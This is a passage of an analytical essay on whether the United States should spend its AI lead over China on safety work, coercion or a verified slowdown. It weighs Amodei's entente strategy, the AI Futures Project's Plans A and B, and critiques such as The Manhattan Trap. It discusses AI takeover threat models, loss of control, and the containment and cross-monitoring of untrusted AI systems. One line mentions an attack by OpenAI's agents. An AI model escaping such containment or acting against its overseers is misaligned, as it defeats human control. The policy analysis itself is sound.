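Amodei described one such version, which he called an "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine, prosperity and peace. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use that AI to achieve robust military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme.

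As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off if they stopped competing and took the same offer than if they faced a stronger enemy. Aschenbrenner's offer to China, published a few months earlier, worked in much the same way. This strategy is coercive even though it doesn't require bombing data centres, because overwhelming force backs the terms.

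The coalition would use the lead to turn better AI into better weapons, and then to hold that advantage while the other countries decide. Amodei said the advantage might be only temporary but didn't say how long it would last. The closest he came to a figure was the 18-month reserve in his ChinaTalk example a few months later. If the coalition needs 18 months, the United States would have to double or triple the lead that Dan Wang now estimates before it could use any of it for safety work.

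Eighteen months may also be too short. Arms production, alliances and trade change more slowly than software, and Amodei's coalition has to win over much of the world before its adversaries feel isolated. The coalition could save time by having the AI design the weapons and run the factories, but it would then be relying on that AI for its defence well before it had finished checking it.

The order of events is also a problem, because the coalition would offer its terms after gaining superiority. An adversary that understands the strategy has a strong reason to prevent that superiority, by sabotage if it has no better option. An adversary that waits for the terms must trust a coalition that no longer needs to keep its word. Once China had given up advanced AI, it would have no way to compel the democracies to keep sharing the benefits. The coalition could make its promise more believable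 by sharing many of the benefits in advance, but that would shorten the lead that makes the offer persuasive.

### A national project

MIRI's technical governance team considered a more forceful version in its 2025 research agenda, which describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, the US government sets up a national project, races to develop advanced AI, and uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development everywhere. In another, countries hold one another back through sabotage and the threat of it. In a third, governments intervene about as little as they do now. The fourth, which MIRI prefers, is to build the means to restrict dangerous AI internationally and then halt frontier development altogether. MIRI judges that the other three each carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

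A national project, like the merger Aschenbrenner wanted, would end the race among American laboratories. It would also partly answer Critch's second objection, because an elected government has a better claim to use force than a company does. But foreign governments would hardly see American control of their AI as legitimate, and Critch's point about trust and haste becomes more serious when the competitor that feels threatened has nuclear weapons.

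In this scenario, the project must build the system, align it, secure it against theft, and then extend its control to every country that could build another, all before a rival catches up or attacks. Yudkowsky estimates that alignment alone could take two years longer than careless development. Aschenbrenner's figure of six months is much more manageable, so the case for a national project is much stronger for someone who shares his optimism about alignment.

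Using the lead to stop or disable rivals would, if it worked, give a few people extraordinary power. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) predicts that even if companies manage to align their AI, a tiny group or a single person could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AI systems would offer them options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. A project designed to end the competition would aim for that result and leave no rival to object to what the winners did next.

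A government with such a lead might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, which is far longer than most people expect an AI lead to last. It proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected, but it never used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, although some prominent people urged it to threaten or attack. The comparison is imperfect because the early American arsenal was small and using it would have killed a great many people, whereas an advanced AI might be able to disable a data centre without hurting anyone. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a president with a lead of only months would act in time.

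### Plan B

The AI Futures Project has described the most concrete plan for a confrontation with China, though the group doesn't favour that plan. It recommends Plan A, a verified agreement with China to slow down. Plan B is the main alternative for an American government that takes the danger seriously but has no strong agreement.

Marsh gives the first account of Plan B in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog. In this plan, the United States builds a robust lead of at least one year and develops the most capable AGI systems it can still control. It then uses up the lead by having those systems do alignment research. It coordinates with AI projects that are willing to cooperate and sabotages those that aren't, such as Chinese projects.

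By 2026 the group was using the phrase "burn the lead" for Plan C, in which the United States adds safeguards while it races but can't slow down by more than a few months without China winning. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan B is like Plan C except that the United States also fights China, degrading its AI capability so that it can't catch up. Mowshowitz describes the purpose as buying a time buffer.

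Attacking rivals therefore does a different job in Plan B than in Yudkowsky's argument. A pivotal act comes after the alignment work and ends the need for a lead. Under Plan B the United States attacks earlier, to make the lead long enough for the alignment work. If sabotage sets the rival back by D months, the time available for safety becomes

S = L + D − R,

where R is again the reserve. With a lead of six to nine months, sabotage would have to add three to six months just to reach Marsh's minimum of a year, and more if the United States also wanted a reserve at the end. Nobody has a good estimate of D. Chinese retaliation would also reduce it, because what counts is how much longer the delay is in China than in America.

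Marsh thinks sabotage would gain much less time than an agreement and could plausibly lead to a third world war. Milder forms of sabotage may not gain enough time, and the forms more likely to do so look increasingly like acts of war. Some people are prepared to go that far. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported in September that a former national security adviser from the Obama years wanted the United States to begin preparing drills and to consider strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI.

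Supporters of confrontation can answer that the threat of action might achieve most of what they want. Marsh takes this argument seriously. If the United States could sabotage Chinese data centres effectively, or had a law that let it pool its companies' computing power, China would do worse without an agreement and would have more reason to sign one. But the same preparations would make racing more attractive to Americans and would frighten China into making its own preparations. Marsh can't tell in general which effect is larger. If the United States already wants a deal and China is stalling, better American options might persuade China to negotiate. If both sides are fairly keen on a deal, those options might only tempt the United States to hold out for better terms.

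In the group's short scenarios, as Kokotajlo describes them, the United States and China negotiate, but the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. China finds this unacceptable and the talks fail. In Plan B, sabotage and escalation follow. The fight over the lead therefore starts with the American refusal of inspections, when an agreement was still possible.

Plan B also leaves open how the competition ends. Sabotage lengthens the lead, but China can rebuild, and a safe American AI doesn't stop it from trying again. Marsh sees several possible endings and likes none of them. The United States could use AI that it still controls to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on China and everyone else. Handing control to superhuman AI systems earlier, before it knows whether they are aligned, might make this easier but would sacrifice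 much of the safety that the extra months were meant to provide. China could anticipate either move and escalate.

The two countries could also still make a deal later. By then, each would have spent years producing chips in a hostile environment, so each would find the other's stock much harder to verify, and more would be at stake in the negotiations.

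## The case for trading the lead for an agreement

The AI Futures Project would prefer the agreement to come before any sabotage. If China slows down too, the United States can go slowly for as long as the agreement lasts without falling behind, however short its lead was. People who hold this view see the lead mainly as something to bargain with. The leader gives up its advantage, or promises not to press it, in exchange for a slowdown that both countries accept and can verify.

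The group published its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In its forecast, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody intervenes. In the plan, Washington and Beijing delay it until 2040, as the AI Futures Project explained when it announced the scenario. A country that slows down alone has S = L − R months for safety work, so with a lead of six to nine months it gets nine at the very most. Under an agreement,

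S = T,

where T is the number of months the agreement holds. The United States needs no reserve during that time, because China can't overtake it without breaking the terms. Ten years is 120 months, so each month of today's lead would bring between 13 and 20 months of delay. The price is that the lead itself disappears.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described the bargain more bluntly. In the reader's account, the United States spends some of its lead on several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave the agreement, and bets that this is still better than the alternative.

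### How Plan A would work

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the plan's scenario, several models as alarming as Claude Mythos Preview convince the American government in the late 2020s that it has no control over events while the race continues, and the president proposes a joint regime to China. The group assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, including agreeing to the regime. Everyone else behaves as the group thinks they really would, which includes trying to cheat, so the group has to explain why China would agree.

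Washington and Beijing would begin by declaring their computing power and pausing all new training runs. Then they would take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check that they comply.

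Existing chips are a little harder to find. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could find many of the others through sales records. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The chips' owners would move them to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where the other country's auditors could install equipment to monitor what the chips were doing. According to 80,000 Hours, the first hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

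This equipment doesn't exist yet, though Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in a year or two. Friedman is less hopeful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

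Companies would also have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, which the group calls total research transparency, but they would keep the weights secret. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the explanation that the weights of an expert-level model would greatly help a hidden project, because on the scenario's default path AI needs only two months to get from the level of the best human experts to superintelligence.

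Training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep building and selling models below it. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant people, and AI systems of that level then spend years on alignment research. Nobody assumes these systems are trustworthy, so they work in data centres they can't easily escape from, while AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted to save their few months for when AI was advanced enough to study and to help, and Plan A would provide several years at that point.

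Ten years might still not be enough. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A. He compares adopting the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the other options are worse.

### Why a country that is behind might accept a tie

China has the same reasons as America to fear a loss of control, and it has another reason to want an agreement because it is losing the race. In the scenario, the United States is well ahead in 2029, and its larger supply of chips is widening the gap. A shared ceiling would let China catch up and then guarantee that America didn't pull away again. The group thinks Beijing could prefer this enforced tie to a race it expected to lose.

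But China would have to expect to lose the AI race before it accepted such an agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, estimates the American lead at about eight months, but lists many areas in which China leads, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and drones. A confident, rising power might not believe that it could lose everything by being eight months behind in AI, even if that were true, and so would see no need for such an invasive agreement.

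One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, or failed to see the danger of being a few months behind, the case for Chinese consent would be much weaker. The author added that the United States would then be more likely to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually has more reason to want one. That is true, but whatever makes one country more willing to agree makes the other less willing, so both would sign only if they feared the technology more than each other. Friedman sees the same difficulty in the terms, which would give China access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make.

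The history of nuclear weapons suggests to some people that China will not negotiate seriously while it is behind in AI. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that a credible conversation about controlling AI will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. The Soviet Union signed its first agreement limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States. If China behaves the same way, the American lead is an obstacle to an agreement and has little value as a bargaining chip.

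*Before parity* suggests a smaller exchange in the meantime. When a new model clearly exceeded the state of the art, the leading country would give others time to strengthen their defences, and Beijing would promise the same restraint if one of its models ever moved ahead. As with Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, the leader would give up very little of its lead, and researchers would gain little extra time for alignment work.

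### Hidden chips and hidden ideas

If inspectors find 98.5 percent of China's chips, China could still use the remaining 1.5 percent to build a dangerous AI in secret. In the scenario, such a project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the hidden project would have about half a percent of the computing power AI research had before the deal. The group calculates that the project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. The group puts the chance that it would both stay secret and finish in time at less than 10 percent, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying.

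One reader of the group's blog objected that China could gain from signing the agreement and cheating on it even if its secret project failed, because slowing America down could be a goal in itself. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, makes a broader version of this argument. It expects American courts to make American companies obey any rules, and the Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China obeys them. It compares China's expected conduct to Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear treaties.

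That is a good argument against an exchange of promises. It is weaker against Plan A, in which American auditors would be inside Chinese data centres and wouldn't need to rely on Chinese courts. China could still use its hidden chips, but the great majority of its chips would be monitored, and it would have to slow its main projects as much as America did. The argument is stronger for the period before the inspections work. If American companies stopped training the day the agreement was signed and the monitoring equipment arrived two years later, China could use those two years to catch up and move ahead.

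New ideas are harder to inspect than chips. In a discussion of the group's announcement, one critic argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A does too little to stop them. Alexander concedes that once academic computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, an agreement that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible. The group's answer is to get most progress from more chips and discourage new algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Publication lets each country see what the other is doing, but it also gives most of the results to anyone who cheats.

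### What happens if the agreement collapses

Arms agreements do end. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. According to Friedman, the authors of Plan A estimate a 48 percent chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is

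1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 6.3 percent a year,

and the agreement lasts for a little over seven of the ten years on average. Even after allowing for collapse, then, the United States would get about ten times as much time as it could by spending the whole of a nine-month lead alone. It would have no lead in either case when the time ran out.

However, the years after a collapse could be worse than the present. By then many companies in both countries would know how to build the most advanced systems, and they would have far more chips. The United States would also have lost the lead that let it offer China a tie in 2029, so it would have nothing comparable to offer for a renewal in 2036.

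Plan A replaces the lead with mutually assured compute destruction, a threat that each country holds over the other. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If the agreement broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. China could likewise move to seize the American data centres. Both countries would resume competing with much less computing power, so neither would gain much by leaving the agreement.

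Friedman thinks this could just as easily cause a crisis. A country that expects to lose its data centres has a reason to strike or seize its rival's first, and a false alarm could destroy both. Nuclear deterrence works partly because the weapons survive a first strike, while these data centres are vulnerable by design. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Its critic also finds no procedure for settling such disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to ban a new training method. The authors answer that even this would be a significant improvement on the present, and that they would welcome a better procedure.

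Another commenter on the announcement would rather governments dismantled much of the world's chip industry at the outset. He argues that rebuilding the chip factories and the machines that equip them would take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart immediately if the agreement collapsed. One Plan A author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about hidden chips. 100,000 of them would matter little beside Plan A's vast data centres, but might be a real advantage if nobody else had many.

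### Threatening to throttle China

In their October 2026 *Lawfare* article, Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, argue that China won't settle for permanent second place, so the United States has to seek a mutual deal. They don't rely on Beijing becoming frightened on its own, and say the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get that deal. In the words of their subtitle, America would "trade throttling for pacing".

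The threat works by changing what China can expect if it refuses a deal. A tie is worth little to China if refusing means staying six to nine months behind with a fair chance of catching up, but it is worth a lot if refusing means falling two years behind. Chip controls are the obvious way to widen the gap.

This is coercion, and it counts as decisive action because it would suspend the competition if it succeeded. But its purpose is to gain time for safety work. Plan B uses coercion to lengthen the American lead, and Amodei's 2024 strategy used it to make America's adversaries give up the competition. Salib and Goldstein would use it to get a slowdown that binds America too. If China gave in, the threat would use up none of America's lead, because nobody would have to carry it out. The United States would then not have to choose between safety work and decisive action.

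China would give in only if it also believed that the throttling would stop once it complied. Export controls that stay in place whatever China does, as Amodei would like, give it no reason to agree. But lifting the controls would give China more chips, which America couldn't easily take back if it suspected cheating. America could reduce this problem by releasing chips in stages and only to data centres that its auditors can inspect. Friedman recommends a similar approach, with narrow obligations first, limited inspections, and export-control relief that is reversible and conditional on China's conduct.

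The threat also has to be strong, and American policy is unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group wrote that the controls could move toward a transactional approach to China or toward strict enforcement, but that a middle path was more likely than either. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would work poorly under a middle path. Loose controls wouldn't frighten Beijing, and if Washington had already relaxed them for ordinary trade concessions, it couldn't offer the same relief again in exchange for pacing.

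### Reciprocal restraint and second place

Four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published Hal Brands's commentary *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). Brands, a foreign policy scholar, argues that if the United States is considering pausing or pacing AI, it also has to get serious about ensuring that China shows the same restraint. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* had reported similar reasoning in July about a much shorter delay, after the American government kept Anthropic's Fable model off the market for some weeks. If the government made a habit of such caution, the reasoning went, it would slow the whole American industry, and the United States could safely be that careful only if it found a way to keep China from exploiting the delay.

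Salib and Goldstein also want restraint on both sides, but that could mean either slowing equally or accepting a shared ceiling. Suppose that China is eight months behind and both countries cut their speed in half. China then needs 16 months to reach America's current level, and America stays ahead, as Brands says it can in the headline of his commentary. Under a shared ceiling, China catches up in the original eight months, and after that the two are level. Equal slowing keeps America ahead, which Salib and Goldstein say China will not accept permanently. A ceiling removes that objection but gives up the American lead, which Brands wants to keep.

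Chinese commentators saw Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve the existing order. In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, the analyst Zhang Xiaorong called it a move to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Other analysts said that testing and audit requirements would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, and that America was using safety to preserve its technological advantage. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic was buying enormous amounts of computing power and preparing to sell shares while it asked others to slow down. Two days earlier, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw no real difference between Amodei and the American politicians who rejected any moratorium, and who thought both wanted to contain China.

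These articles appeared in a party newspaper, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese negotiators might accept in private. They also responded to a proposal that kept the chip controls and the American lead. The articles therefore support Salib and Goldstein's premise about second place, but they don't show that China would refuse a tie. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", saying they would hamper global governance of AI. His statement at least leaves room for negotiations.

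A rival may distrust an agreement for reasons other than its terms. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Someone who thinks that way may see even an equal agreement as a step towards defeat.

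Mowshowitz takes Plan A seriously but doesn't endorse it. He thinks there is probably no agreement both countries could accept if China insists on equality and America insists on staying ahead, and that even a very wise American government couldn't concede equality without getting a lot in return. But he doesn't think the idea is hopeless. Peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until they were signed, and the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to do things within weeks that nobody had thought politically possible. With AI this powerful, both countries would have so much to gain from a deal that they might find one.

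Neither government was close to that point in September 2026. Catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that the two countries weren't ready to slow down, though they had plenty to discuss. The Center for American Progress warned that important groups might not engage with the idea of pacing until one of the governments treated it as at least possible. Plan A is unlikely to happen even by its writers' own estimates. Friedman reports individual estimates of between 3 and 15 percent, and 80,000 Hours gives their range for Plan A or something like it as 5 to 20 percent.

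## Two reasons for refusing to spend a lead: never slow down, and never race

Plan A would trade the American lead for time, while Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and others would use a lead for safety work or for stopping rivals. Some critics reject all of these plans. One group thinks losing any of the American lead over China would be too dangerous, so the United States must not slow down at all. Another thinks pursuing a lead causes the dangers the lead is meant to protect against, and that nobody should race to superintelligence.

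### Why a lost lead might never come back

Five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Marc Thiessen warned in his Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026) that Americans might panic, slow down and lose the AI race to China. His main argument comes from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

Thiessen says that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by producing missiles faster. But AI systems, unlike missiles, help build their successors, so the country with the better AI also improves it faster. Brose concludes that a country that has fallen behind may find it impossible "to ever catch up". He wants America to be as careful as humanly possible, but says it can't slow down.

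On this view, a government can reverse most policy mistakes, such as a bad tax, but it may be unable to regain its lead if a pause for safety lets China overtake.

President Trump went further than Brose that month. In posts on 14 September he called AI risk a hoax, and Stan (2026), in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*, reported that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would want to be regulated. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Asked that week whether he would support slowing AI development because of safety fears, he refused, citing China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

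The attack by OpenAI's agents shows that at least some of the danger is real. If it were all a hoax, there would be no point in spending even a ten-year lead on safety. Brose's argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on denying the danger.

Leavy (2026) criticised Amodei's proposal on different grounds in the British magazine UnHerd. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* says a country can win at AI either by publishing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks pacing threatens both, because it delays superintelligence and depends on every model having an owner who can withdraw it if something goes wrong, which nobody can do with published weights. He argues that China already leads in open models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months.

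However, the two ways of winning conflict. An American company that published its best model would give its rivals the model that put it ahead. This would also spend the lead, but on influence and market share. Anyone who wants to preserve the whole lead should object to publishing at least as strongly as to a pause.

### From a compounding lead to no month to spare

Suppose Brose is right that the speed of AI research depends on how good a country's AI already is. Suppose also that China is eight months behind and otherwise in the same position as the United States. In eight months China will have what America has today, and it will then improve as fast as America is improving now. If A(t) is America's capability at time t and C(t) is China's, then

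C(t) = A(t − 8).

This is true however steeply A rises. The gap in capability keeps growing, but the gap in time stays at eight months. As Brose says, China never catches up as long as America doesn't slow down.

Now suppose America pauses for three months. Its lead shrinks from eight months to five, but China still can't catch up, because compounding protects a five-month lead in the same way as an eight-month one. America would lose its lead for good only if it paused for more than eight months.

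Faster progress also means that each remaining month of lead gives a larger advantage in capability. With Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, a leader eight months ahead can handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as its follower can. If AI research sped up in both countries until the doubling time was half that, the leader could pause for three months and, with the five months it had left, still handle tasks about 3.5 times as long.

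So Brose's argument is a good reason never to fall behind. It justifies keeping some of the lead in reserve, but not necessarily all of it. According to Bauschard, Amodei accepts a limit of this kind, since he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects.

Supporters of keeping the lead whole can add that nobody knows how long it is. If there is a one in ten chance that it is less than three months, a three-month pause has a one in ten chance of putting China in front, perhaps permanently. They can also argue that five months isn't enough to turn better AI into better weapons or defences, or that a slowdown would be politically hard to end. These are serious reasons for keeping much of the lead in reserve, and with a lead of six to nine months they might leave nothing to spend. But they depend on how long the lead is. If it were two years, misjudging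 it by three months would still leave plenty of time for safety work.

The model also leaves out distillation, which makes China's speed depend partly on America's AI as well as its own. Distillation makes a lead easier to lose, but also easier to recover than Brose suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* responds differently to the fear of being overtaken. It puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute.

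Brose himself has described advantages in military technology as much less permanent. In a May interview, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Douthat (2026) asked him about the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and Brose replied that whatever the United States fields will give it only "a fleeting advantage". He was talking about weapons, not AI models, so he wasn't contradicting himself. But if AI wins wars through drones and other weapons that an enemy soon learns to counter, even a permanent lead in models might not give a country permanent military superiority. Brose also runs a company that sells such weapons to the American government and benefits when the government feels it has to hurry.

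### *The Manhattan Trap*

The best-known case against racing at all, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), starts from the racers' own assumptions. Katzke and Futerman grant that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They also grant that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Aschenbrenner and Amodei use similar assumptions to argue that the United States has to build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

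The first is war. If China believes an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. A limited attack on data centres, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, might seem less risky to China than permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict.

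They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States might keep the project secret, but China could watch American electricity use, construction sites and researchers' movements. Or China might hold back because it thinks it can still win. That requires a very close race, in which the "safety-buffer" that people want from a lead would be "completely absent".

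This last point is the most direct challenge to spending a lead on safety. A lead long enough for months of careful work may also be long enough to alarm China into attacking. Better security makes matters worse in one respect, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that slow progress would be unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage, because the technology would spread and rivals would see the danger in time to interfere. The advantage therefore has to come from a sudden jump in capability, which leaves very little time to work out how to control the new system. Methods that worked on weaker systems may also fail. They conclude that people who expect a decisive advantage should also expect control to be unusually hard, but they don't estimate how likely a loss of control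 is.

The third danger arises if America wins the race. Whoever controlled the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too, and could more easily carry out a coup, which might end the democracy the race was meant to defend.

Much of this trap can be avoided if AI gives a large but gradual advantage, because progress would be slow enough to allow some correction and China would have less reason to strike first. The prediction of war is also hard to test. China is behind and hasn't attacked American data centres, but that could be because it doesn't expect AI to give a decisive advantage, or because it still hopes to catch up. The danger might appear only with a lead as long as the one Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

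A war could also start without an attack on data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

### Whether both countries would rather hold back

People who accept these dangers often reply that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs, in which the first number is America's and the second is China's:

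| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the probability that China holds back, America does better by holding back too when

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9.

America would therefore need to be only about 11 percent confident that China would show restraint. This is why Katzke and Futerman say inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

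The 11 percent depends on illustrative numbers, and small changes to them matter a great deal. In the table, holding back alone is just one point worse than a race between both countries, but Brose thinks it would be a historic disaster. If America's payoff in that case were −10 instead of 0, it would need to be 58 percent confident that China was holding back before holding back itself. And if racing alone were worth more than 10 to America, because it expected to win safely and gain enormously, it would race even if it were certain of Chinese restraint. If China saw things the same way, the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma after all.

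Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy. This has become harder to believe, because the companies closest to recursive self-improvement sell AI widely and use the same models for customers and for their own research. Inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous research from ordinary product development in the same buildings, and might see many commercial and military secrets.

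### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, made a simpler objection in *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to the plan for a coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Tegmark says the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either finishes.

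He expects this because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the democracies scale up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also think AI could take over, and differ from him only in predicting that they will keep control. He challenges them to publish a plan for doing so. He argues that a company can't excuse itself by saying its plan is secret, because if it lost the race it would want the winner to have that plan. The argument is clever, but a company might still keep a method secret if it also made the company's models more capable.

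Tegmark would still go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it as they do for medicines and aircraft. A company wanting to build AGI would first have to show, with numbers, that the risk was low enough, as jet engine makers have to show a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. The United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines, and then press other countries to follow.

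His definition doesn't resolve most of the difficulty, because regulators would still have to decide what counts as controllable. A controllable system might also help people build an uncontrollable one. The comparison with medicines is also weak because a country that bans an unsafe drug protects its own patients even if its neighbours allow it, while a ban on AGI protects nobody if another country builds it.

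Stefan Bauschard argues that Amodei is inconsistent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but Bauschard says Amodei's discussion of China assumes that the same systems will obey the state that owns them. Bauschard asks why the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

This isn't quite a contradiction, because someone can fear two outcomes without believing that both will happen. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers two possibilities: that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and that they will avoid those risks and be able to dominate democracies militarily. But he also says there that American companies are "carefully preventing" the alignment risks. If they were doing so reliably, he would have much less reason to ask for a slowdown. Bauschard is right that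 the case for an American lead assumes a degree of control that the rest of the essay puts in doubt.

Bauschard also argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. This is similar to the first danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, but it could arise even if superintelligence wouldn't be decisive, as long as Chinese leaders believed it might be.

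### The reply that the race has already begun

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues against refusing to race. He thinks China has a clear path to being competitive once it takes AGI seriously, so if America abstained, it would end up in second place or in the tight race he fears most. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he writes. He also thinks only American leadership can realistically bring about an international regime to limit superintelligence.

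It is less clear that China is running the same race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI, but they invest far less than American ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors, including through its sale of shares, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

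American companies have also used the idea of a race to get money and avoid regulation. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer warns that such stories could become self-fulfilling.

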